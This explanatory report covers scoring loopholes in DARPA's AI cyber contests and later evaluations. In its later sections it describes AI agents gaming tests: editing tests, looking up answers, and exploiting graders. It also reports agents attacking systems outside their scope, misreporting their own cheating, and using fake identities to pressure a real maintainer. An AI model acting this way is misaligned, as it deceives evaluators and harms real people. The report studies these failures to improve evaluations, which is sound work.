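- **Changing the test:** A patch could not alter the harness to hide the flaw, or rewrite the functional tests so that it passed. The June guide added both bans. A patch that broke them scored zero and counted as inaccurate.
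- **Recognising the organisers' work:** Systems could not look for planted flaws by identifying the organisers' coding style, or by comparing a project with its public version.
- **Memorising answers:** Teams could not train a model to act as a lookup table from known projects to their flaws.
- **Exploiting the formula:** Teams could not use the scoring algorithm to gain points without addressing flaws.

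Recognising the organisers' code is the clearest example of a method that could score well in the contest but be useless elsewhere. Specialists had recently inserted most of the flaws into established software, so unusual code was a good place to look. A flaw that a project's own developers had introduced years earlier would not stand out in the same way.

Alongside the rule against exploiting the formula, the organisers admitted that they "cannot rule out loopholes in the design or implementation". They said, as DARPA had said in 2014, that exploiting one would be against the spirit of the competition. They planned audits to check that teams had followed both the explicit restrictions and the contest's "underlying ethos", and reserved the right to add rules at any time. Teams unsure about a strategy could ask for an opinion.

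Human review was more practical than in 2016 because reviewers could read the patches as changes to source code, but they still had to judge what made a patch "unrealistic". Intent was also hard to judge with these systems. If a language model deleted every call that freed memory, its builders might never have thought of doing so. The ban on superman defenses could still cover the patch, but it would be harder to say the team had set out to exploit the scoring.

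### What changed after the semifinal

Most of these bans were already in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), including the admission about loopholes. The scoring changed much more:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, March 2025 rules | Final, June 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy penalty depended on | Number of wrong submissions across all projects | Share of wrong submissions in each project | The same, but much milder |
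| Patch without the team's own PoV | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rivals' PoVs used to test patches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate PoV | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No effect on accuracy |
| Patch that failed functional tests | Inaccurate | No effect on accuracy | No effect on accuracy |
| Explicit ban on changing the harness or tests | No | No | Yes |

In the semifinal, each wrong submission counted towards a penalty on the team's whole score, so a CRS could not give up on one project and guess freely there. But the fixed count was also hard on a CRS that made a few mistakes among many good submissions. Basing the penalty on the share of submissions that were wrong removed that problem, but applying it to each project separately let a CRS give up on one project and guess there without risking its score on the others.

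According to Zhang and colleagues, requiring teams to find their own PoV before patching had held back systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. Testing patches against every team's PoVs solved this problem and made the test stricter.

The organisers also stopped asking for a "proof of understanding". In the semifinal, a CRS had to identify the change that introduced the flaw and name the sanitizer that would detect it. This was meant to show that the CRS could identify what it had found, which the 2016 format had not required. In the final, a crash the organisers could reproduce was enough for PoV points, although bundles gave some incentive to work out how findings were connected.

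DARPA's 2023 draft rules offered a 5% bonus for a patch that passed a linter, a program that checks code for style problems and common mistakes. DARPA intended this as a stand-in for whether human maintainers would accept the patch, which it acknowledged was difficult to measure. A system could have earned the bonus by tidying a bad patch. DARPA removed the bonus before the semifinal to focus the teams on finding and fixing flaws, and neither the semifinal nor the final replaced it with a direct measure of acceptability.

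The draft also gave half credit to a patch that broke one feature and 20% credit to a patch that broke two. From the semifinal onwards, a patch that failed the functional tests earned nothing.

DARPA first banned systems from comparing versions of a project. It then allowed such comparisons in the semifinal because they are a common analysis technique, but modified the projects' histories to make them less useful for finding planted flaws. For the final, DARPA again banned comparisons with a project's public version, though systems could still study the proposed changes that the organisers gave them as part of a task.

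Before the final, the organisers also held three unscored exhibition rounds. In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits welcomed these as a chance to improve its system between rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that the rounds helped teams and organisers identify problems in time to fix them.

### Trail of Bits' criticism of the draft

DARPA asked for public comments on the 2023 draft. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, published in January 2024, Trail of Bits generally approved of the format but asked for four changes. DARPA eventually made three of them, at least in large part. It said it had revised the rules in response to public feedback, though other commenters may have raised the same points.

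The first concern was memorisation. DARPA's sample challenge put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A language model could have recalled such a flaw from its training data, so its success would have been little evidence of how well it could find new ones. Trail of Bits wanted the organisers to avoid flaws disclosed before the models' training data ended. For the semifinal, DARPA limited flaws based on existing ones to less than a third of those it planted. For the final, specialists wrote most of the flaws by hand to avoid this problem.

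Trail of Bits also worried that teams would tune their systems to projects they knew about in advance, and recommended keeping at least 65% of the challenges secret. DARPA named two of the semifinal's five projects months beforehand: the Linux kernel and Jenkins, a tool for automating software development. At most 60% of the projects could therefore have been secret, which falls short of the recommendation if it is measured by project. DARPA disclosed none of the final's projects in advance.

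Secrecy didn't prevent all preparation. The final's projects used the format of OSS-Fuzz, a public service that tests open-source software, and five teams collected test inputs from public sources beforehand. But preparing for a large pool of real software is more useful outside the contest than tuning a system to two named projects.

The third concern was that the scoring might reject correct answers on a technicality. The same memory error can fit several official categories, but the draft required a CRS to name the exact sanitizer that would detect it. The semifinal kept this requirement. The final dropped it, along with the rest of the proof of understanding, and also accepted crashes that did not come from a sanitizer.

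DARPA did not adopt the fourth suggestion, to include speed and memory use in a patch's score. Trail of Bits warned that a team could otherwise submit a correct patch that was too slow for anyone to use, although the same measurement had counted heavily against the company in 2015. DARPA considered separate awards for patches with little effect on performance, but these would not affect the ranking. A patch that made the mail server ten times slower could therefore earn full points if it still passed the functional tests.

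## What the AI Cyber Challenge systems submitted, and how often patches were wrong

Zhang and colleagues report that the seven finalists' systems submitted 2,519 PoVs and 283 patches in the scored round of the AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang's co-authors include Taesoo Kim of the winning Team Atlanta and several employees of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the competition. This gave the group unusually good access, but it also meant that some of them were judging their own work.

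The 48 scored projects came from 24 open-source code bases and contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total after a further review. The systems collectively found 54 and patched 43. Those counts didn't change, so the correction raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

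The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

### What separated the teams

The table shows where each team's points came from. The accuracy penalty in the last column has already reduced the other figures.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Final score | Lost to accuracy penalty |
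|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

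Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for six days without human help. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, then almost stopped scoring partway through. Wireshark probably triggered both collapses, because its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for PoVs than any team except Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every project based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

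The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which system was best at finding and repairing flaws. But a system that broke down and submitted nothing in 2025 earned no points, whereas an idle system could have come third in 2016.

### How the rules shaped submissions

All seven teams submitted each new PoV as soon as they had it. They had no reason to wait, since a PoV lost value with time and a working duplicate didn't reduce accuracy. The teams tried to filter out duplicates, for example by comparing crash reports, but only 241 of the 2,519 PoVs counted towards accuracy, and nearly all the rest must have been duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, which was all its system produced after the scheduler failed, and earned 1.5 points for them. Under the March rules, which treated duplicates as inaccurate, the same submissions would have reduced the team's score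 for that project to almost nothing.

Some systems made the opposite mistake and discarded PoVs that would have scored. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each PoV up to 100 times, but some finalists' systems discarded it after one try.

Teams had to be more careful with patches, because a redundant patch did reduce accuracy. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug programmed their systems to find the smallest set of patches that stopped every known PoV. For example, a system might have three PoVs for the mail server: a long subject line, a long sender address and a malformed date. It has one patch that limits subject lines, one that limits everything copied into the same block of memory, and one that corrects the handling of dates. The last two patches stop all three PoVs, so the system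 submits only those.

This is close to what a maintainer would want, and the accuracy rule encouraged it. The teams differed mainly in timing. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits submitted patches as soon as they had recalculated the set, while Shellphish waited at least an hour in case a better set emerged. In a six-hour window, that hour lowered each patch's score by half a point out of six. According to Trail of Bits, 42-b3yond-6ug's system could also recognise when different crashes came from the same flaw.

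In one project, however, the formula allowed more points for separate patches than for a tidier combined one. The organisers had planted five flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a proxy server, by repeating the same mistake at five places in one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five places together. As a result, three systems repaired flaws for which they had no PoV. A single patch for all five flaws could earn at most 6 points, while five separate patches could earn up to 30.

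Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws that their systems couldn't trigger. They limited how many of these they submitted and held them back:

| Team | When it submitted a patch without a PoV | Most the patch could earn in a six-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Theori | After at least 45 minutes, if its patches based on PoVs had been succeeding | 5.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Halfway through the window | 4.5 |
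| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.25 |

Lacrosse gave up almost half of a patch's value by waiting, which left time for a PoV to turn up that could test the guess. The delay was a response to the scoring, but it was also sensible engineering, because an untested patch can waste a maintainer's time.

The teams varied more in how they assessed reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports of suspected flaws, of which 8 were true. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain answered only "correct", and only when they had supporting evidence, so they couldn't score on the five false reports. Theori's system answered "incorrect" whenever a report matched nothing it had found, then changed its answer if evidence appeared. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got 10 and 9 reports right, respectively.

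A system that immediately answered "correct" to every report, without reading any, would have got 8 right and earned 8 points before any penalty. Five of the seven teams earned fewer points for their assessments. Too few points were at stake for this trick to change the ranking, but it shows how little skill that part of the score required.

Bundles supplied about a quarter of all the points. DARPA introduced them to encourage systems to reason about how their findings were related, but the systems wrote most of their patches from a PoV and so already had the link between the two. They got 91 of 99 bundles right. Seven of the others failed because the patch didn't work, and only one was a real mismatch. A maintainer would find the links useful, but most of the bundle points in effect rewarded a successful patch a second time.

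### How Theori lost second place

Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits without its 16.3-point accuracy penalty. The main difference between the two teams' accuracy was in their patches:

| Team | Patches that counted towards accuracy | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23% |
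| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All | 202 | 99 | 49% |

The teams submitted another 81 patches that didn't count either way. Most of these probably failed the functional tests, and the rules exempted such failures from the penalty.

Theori also submitted 21 PoVs that failed, against 3 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad submissions from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on a few projects. They suspect that parts of each system generated patches in parallel without checking properly for duplicates. The three teams that submitted patches without a PoV had the lowest accuracy rates. But if the bursts explain most of the errors, guessing may not have been the main cause.

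The penalty seems to have worked as DARPA intended in this case. Theori's and Trail of Bits' systems would have given a maintainer about the same number of useful patches, but the maintainer would have had to reject 43 from Theori and only 5 from Trail of Bits. Some of the 43 may have been redundant rather than wrong, but sorting them out would still have taken time. Fuzzing Brain's system was even less accurate, but the team would have come fourth with or without its penalty.

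DARPA had also promised to audit the results for breaches of its written bans. Neither its announcement of the results nor Zhang and colleagues' study reports a breach, and all seven finalists kept their places in the standings. But neither source describes what the audits covered or found, so this is only weak evidence that every team complied.

The rules banned looking for signs of the organisers' work, but some of the planted flaws were easy to spot. At least three were back doors labelled with the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in capture-the-flag contests. A system could fix them by deleting the labelled code. Flaws in ordinary software don't have such labels, so success on these is poor evidence of skill at repair.

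### What the official accuracy leaves out

A semantically wrong patch passes the automatic checks but either does not properly fix the flaw or changes intended behaviour. Researchers who study automated repair call any patch that passes such checks "plausible", because the checks can't establish that a patch to a large program is correct.

The official accuracy rates don't measure how often patches were semantically wrong. The organisers counted a patch as inaccurate if it failed to build, fixed no known flaw or was redundant. A semantically wrong patch could count as accurate if it stopped every PoV and passed the functional tests, unless a reviewer caught it afterwards.

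Zhang and colleagues nevertheless put the rate of semantically wrong patches at 16–21% for the more accurate systems. Those figures match the shares of Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' patches that the official scoring counted as inaccurate. They don't come from a hand review of the 99 patches that scored, and the study gives no count of how many of those were semantically wrong. DARPA's count of 43 patched flaws is likewise based on which flaws had a patch that passed the scoring.

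The teams checked their patches more thoroughly than in earlier contests. Before submitting patches, every team except Lacrosse tested them against multiple PoVs when it had them, which was sensible because the rules required a patch to survive rivals' PoVs as well. Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish also asked a language model to judge at least some of their patches. Shellphish then fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any caused a crash.

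All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was due partly to strict filtering and partly to the mix of projects the team patched. Eleven patches is also a small sample. The finalists used language models from mid-2025 and earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so their results are weak evidence about newer models.

### Two simpler agents, checked by hand

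For better evidence on correctness, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, one of eight patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. At least two security experts reviewed the results by hand.

| Agent | Patches that passed the automatic checks | Semantically wrong | Correct |
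|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

The automatic checks alone would have ranked the agents in the wrong order, because MultiRetrieval passed more often but was right less often. They would also have greatly overstated both agents' abilities. The counts imply one patch per flaw, so each agent appeared to fix more of the 63 flaws than all seven finalists combined had patched. After the hand review, the two agents together had correctly fixed 36.

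The finalists' systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent fixed, and the agents fixed 9 that no finalist had patched. The agents had an advantage because they didn't have to find the flaws first or share a computer with dozens of other tasks. But the finalists' patches seem to have been judged less strictly. The 16 flaws and the 27 that both groups fixed add up to DARPA's official total of 43, which suggests that a finalist's patch only had to score, whereas an agent's patch also had to pass the hand review.

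Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the finalists' systems produced semantically wrong patches less often than the two agents. This is plausible because the systems used more PoVs and filters, but the official accuracy figures can't establish it.

### Mistakes and hidden symptoms

The reviewers found several kinds of error in the agents' patches:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Treating the symptom | Adding a fixed limit to a loop that should have ended by itself |
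| Incomplete fix | Making an XML parser safer but omitting a critical security setting |
| Changed behaviour | Producing the wrong colours along the edges of an image |
| New flaw | Removing a call that frees memory, so that the program leaks memory |
| Missing knowledge | Trusting the length that a network packet gives for itself |

The first kind is the closest to the 2015 patches that exited instead of crashing. In several of the Java projects, a specially made file could send the program into an endless loop, which the tests detected by a timeout. A fixed limit ends the loop in time to pass the test but leaves the faulty logic in place. It could also cut short the processing of a large but legitimate file. Zhang and colleagues call using a fixed limit a common error for such flaws. Similarly, when a crash occurred far from its cause, they saw agents add defensive checks near the crash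 instead of correcting the original mistake.

Most of the other examples look like failed attempts at a real repair. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the program from reading past the end of a block of memory, but mishandled the neighbouring pixels that partly determined each pixel's colour. Another patch addressed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its intended folder. It only had to check where the archive's links pointed, but it also rewrote them. The functional tests didn't cover either change.

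Zhang and colleagues don't give a total for each kind of error. Among the flaws they name as examples, ten had patches that changed the program's behaviour and six had patches that treated only the symptom, with some overlap. This suggests that treating only the symptom was common but not the main problem, although the examples may not be representative.

It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a trick. The memory leak in the table came from a patch for a double free in systemd, in which the agent deleted one call that frees memory. DARPA's example of a banned "superman defense" deleted every such call. The agent's patch had a similar effect on a smaller scale, though in a laboratory test with no prize at stake. A reviewer who saw only the code would not know whether the agent had misunderstood the program or was just trying to pass the test.

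Rerunning the input that caused a crash is a common way to check a repair. Meta (2025), which introduces AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI-written security fixes, gives the example of a program that copies text into a space too small to hold it. The suggested fix copies only as much text as will fit. Meta says that rerunning the original input can confirm the fix, and mentions that additional checks are possible. This fix would need them, because the repaired program silently discards the rest of the text. If a mail server shortened an address this way, it might send a message to the wrong person, and the crash test would not reveal the mistake.

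### How far basic techniques would have gone

Zhang and colleagues also compared the finalists with plain fuzzing, run on many processors at once without a language model. Of the 54 flaws the finalists found, fuzzing could also have found 32. The other 22 were mostly in projects where the finalists had only a proposed change to examine. The researchers conclude that a system that used only basic techniques, but reliably, would have placed in the top three.

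This is plausible on a rough calculation. A PoV, a patch and a bundle linking them were worth 12 points at the start of the window and 10.5 points a quarter of the way through, which was about the average time of the finalists' submissions. At 10.5 points per flaw, a system that submitted all three for only 21 flaws would score 220.5 points, just enough for second place.

Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws. Even if all 10 flaws it missed were among the 32 that fuzzing could find, it would still have produced passing patches for 22 of those 32. Counting these 22 assumes that the patches would also have survived rivals' PoVs and that the system could have produced them in time. Some would probably have been semantically wrong, but they would have earned as many points as correct ones unless a reviewer noticed.

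## Language-model agents in cyber contests and tests since 2025

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge relied on language models but did not attack one another. Two months after DARPA announced the winners, other researchers reported on an attack-defence contest in which language models did both the attacking and the defending. As in 2016, defenders could lose points by damaging their own services, and many lost points this way.

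### Attack and defence by copies of one model

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online training platform for hackers. Each 15-minute match had two teams with identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team used one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which AI Cyber Challenge finalists had also used.

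The platform added two scores together:

score = flag points (0 to 300) + availability points (0 to 200)

The flags were secret strings hidden on each machine. An attacker earned 100 points for reaching the flag in an ordinary user's account and 200 for the flag that required full control of the machine. The platform checked throughout the match that the services worked, and twice awarded up to 100 points for availability. A patch earned no points itself and could help only by keeping the opponent out.

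The table shows how the 46 teams did (two in each match).

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

More than half of the teams that patched a flaw lost some availability. Balassone and colleagues found that defenders often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login, and broke services. They attributed this to a limited understanding of the whole system, so the damage looks accidental rather than part of an attempt by defenders to raise their scores.

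The scoring gave the agents little reason to patch. A team that did nothing would have scored 200 points as long as its opponent didn't damage its services. In the published scores, 17 of the 46 teams scored below 200 and only five scored above it, all five by capturing flags. The most common result was a 200–200 draw, and in five of those draws neither team had patched anything.

In one match, on a machine called Juggler, a team found and patched a flaw but lost 29 availability points, and it lost the match to a team that had found and patched nothing. In seven matches, only one side patched, and the patching side won two, lost two and drew three. The sample is too small to show that patching hurt a team's chances, but there is no sign that it helped.

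This was partly because the attackers were weak. Seven of the 13 attackers that got into a machine found no flag in time, so their break-ins scored nothing. The measure in the last row of the table has the same weakness as the security score in the 2016 final, because a defender could meet it by facing an opponent that never broke in.

Balassone and colleagues tested the claim that AI favours attackers over defenders. Teams patched flaws significantly more often than they broke in, but the difference disappeared when patches also had to preserve availability. The researchers interpret this as rough parity, but their data are too sparse to establish it. For the strictest standard of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. The matches were not fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect the agents.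 Far more capable models have also appeared since.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) extends the format to contests between different models. It describes 20-minute matches on ten machines in which a model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and counts wins, ties and losses. This count doesn't show whether the winner repaired anything, as the Juggler match illustrates.

### Cheating in CAISI's old logs

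In most tests of cyber agents, an agent works on a task without an opponent, and a program grades the result. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (late 2025), Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI, the US government's testing institute, found when it searched the logs of its own past tests for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. This covers both grader gaming and "solution contamination", in which an agent obtains information that reveals the answer.

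CAISI had several language models review each log for signs of cheating and averaged their confidence scores to decide which cases to report. People then checked every case in which the cheating had apparently worked. The reviewers could still have missed some cases, so the rates in the table are minimums.

| Test | Task | Shortcut | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from human hacking contests | Finding the answer online | 0.3% |
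| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a particular known flaw | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The CVE-Bench shortcut is the closest to the problems in DARPA's contests. Suppose an agent has to make the mail server stop responding by exploiting its missing length check, but the grader checks only whether the server still responds. An agent that floods the server with traffic will pass even if it never found the flaw. The 2015 qualifier had a similar weakness in how it scored defense, because it treated the absence of a crash as evidence of a repair.

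At least five models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed CVE-Bench tasks in this way. CAISI found that several models had discovered the same loopholes in particular tasks, which suggests a problem with the tasks more than with any one model. Fewer models used the other shortcuts. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by looking up answers, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini accounted for all five cases of passing the tests without a real fix.

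Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked, unlike the lucky guess at a rival's secret bytes in the 2016 final. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading. The low rates in the table therefore partly reflect good test design and don't show that the agents rarely tried to cheat.

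Some of the agents hadn't broken any stated rule. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI acknowledged that its instructions had been unclear. It had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution distorts the measurement whether or not the agent knew it was unintended.

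CAISI took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It kept some access in the cyber tests because agents also used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, and the new CVE-Bench rules count an attempt as a failure if the agent causes the required effect without exploiting the specified flaw.

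CVE-Bench's developers were also closing loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their new version. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that one fix affected three tasks and reduced agents' success rates by up to 10%. The developers also tightened a check that had relied too heavily on traces of an attack in a database's logs.

Other evaluators had already found similar problems. CAISI cites the testing company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass required cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

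### How often newer models tried

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for newer models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The agents had to find flags in simulated computer systems while staying within the task's scope and rules. AISI counted any action that went outside the scope or broke a rule in pursuit of a shortcut, even if it failed. Its figures are therefore much higher than CAISI's and can't be compared with them directly.

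Every model tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports these rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

The agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Sometimes an agent tried several of these in a single run.

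AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. This differs from the result on the impossible benchmarks, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Being able to solve a task honestly reduces an agent's need to cheat, and this isn't an option for any agent on an impossible task.

AISI used a language model to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, refined it to reduce false alarms, and measured how many known cases of cheating it missed. Asking the agents themselves was much less reliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though in some cases an agent considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

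AISI also has people review the logs for its published capability results, and it knows of no case in which successful cheating inflated those results. The review takes time and doesn't always make a test's results reliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

In one case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI has since strengthened its own.

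### When agents left the test

A more serious incident followed within days of that report. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes an exercise in which seven models attempted two simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The attempts didn't succeed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

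The agents were trying to complete their assigned task of solving the simulated network. AISI's mistakes contributed to their behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because it had previously been unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, though, because it also occurred in some runs where the instructions were correct.

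AISI discovered the activity because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow this evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the discovery. AISI then began tightening its controls on internet access, building monitoring that can block actions in real time, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

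Later tests suggest that the behaviour extends beyond one model or one faulty exercise. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Such attacks involve tampering with software that others rely on.

### A head start on the hardest network

A test can also give a misleading result without any cheating. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

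| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said it had expected the test to last much longer. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

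Leaving out a planted route made the test more realistic but removed one way of spotting cheating. CAISI had found that its reviewers were more reliable when they could see the intended solution, because a successful run that looked very different from it deserved a closer look. Reviewers could not make that comparison on Zero Energy, where every successful route was unplanned. An unplanned route can still be a genuine discovery, as the break-ins in the 2016 final were.

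The test's setup also contained a mistake, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent can benefit from such an error without exploiting the scoring, just as the teams in DARPA's first practice event were not to blame for the scoring error that inflated some of their results.

The head start weakens the result as evidence of what the model could have done in a correctly configured test. Still, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure in every attempt shows that the head start alone wasn't enough to solve the network, and the comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute result. The network also had no security team watching it, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Those two conditions were deliberate, not errors, but they limit what the test can show about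 attacks on real companies. To find out how much the setup error mattered, AISI would need to compare these runs with runs in which it had been corrected.

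## Whether these cases count as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, regardless of who or what thought of it. The source hardly matters for a robot arm that learned its behaviour by trial and error. In DARPA's competitions, though, a gain in points could come from an engineer, a language model or a broken machine. It therefore helps to ask of each case whether the score rose, whether it rose against the designers' stated purpose, and who or what chose the behaviour.

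The organisers' stated aims can be used to judge these cases. Price and colleagues say they looked for ways a team could score well without improving automated defence, which is close to a definition of specification gaming, although they don't use the term. For the later competition, DARPA defined a patch as a change that removes the flaw while preserving the software's intended functionality, and wanted the score to reflect real-world value instead of "competition-specific achievements".

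| Case | Did the score rise? | Was this against the stated purpose? | Who or what chose it? | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit patches, 2015 | Yes | Mostly | Engineers | Yes, if the exit only replaced a crash |
| Removed padding, 2016 | Yes, by avoiding penalties | Partly | Engineers | Borderline |
| Doing nothing, 2016 | It would have | Yes | Nobody | No, but it reveals a loophole |
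| Decoys, 2016 | Unclear | Partly | Engineers | No, a tactic against rivals |
| Semantically wrong patches, 2025 | Only if reviewers missed them | Yes | Language models, for unknown reasons | By outcome, yes; by motive, unknown |

### Tricks aimed at the measurement

The exit patches best fit the term "specification gaming", because making a program exit where it would have crashed did little for its users and mainly changed what the organisers' test recorded.

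Trail of Bits' patches also ended the program, but did so before an invalid memory access could happen. Trail of Bits presented this as an ordinary defence and wrote that the method would work on real software as well as on the contest's programs. The term "exit patch" therefore covers both a trick and a crude but legitimate repair, and the two could not be told apart by their scores.

In a very similar case from the 2016 final, team Shellphish added code to its patches that stopped a program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the protected page that stood in for a secret. The few network filters that other teams used similarly cut off connections containing data that looked like a reference to the page, according to Price and colleagues.

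On the mail server, such a patch would protect the contest's secret but leave the flaw in place, so an attacker could still read everyone's mail. Real companies also scan outgoing traffic for secrets, but a real defender rarely has a single secret at an address known in advance. Engineers chose this defence, which could raise the security score but would lose most of its value outside the contest.

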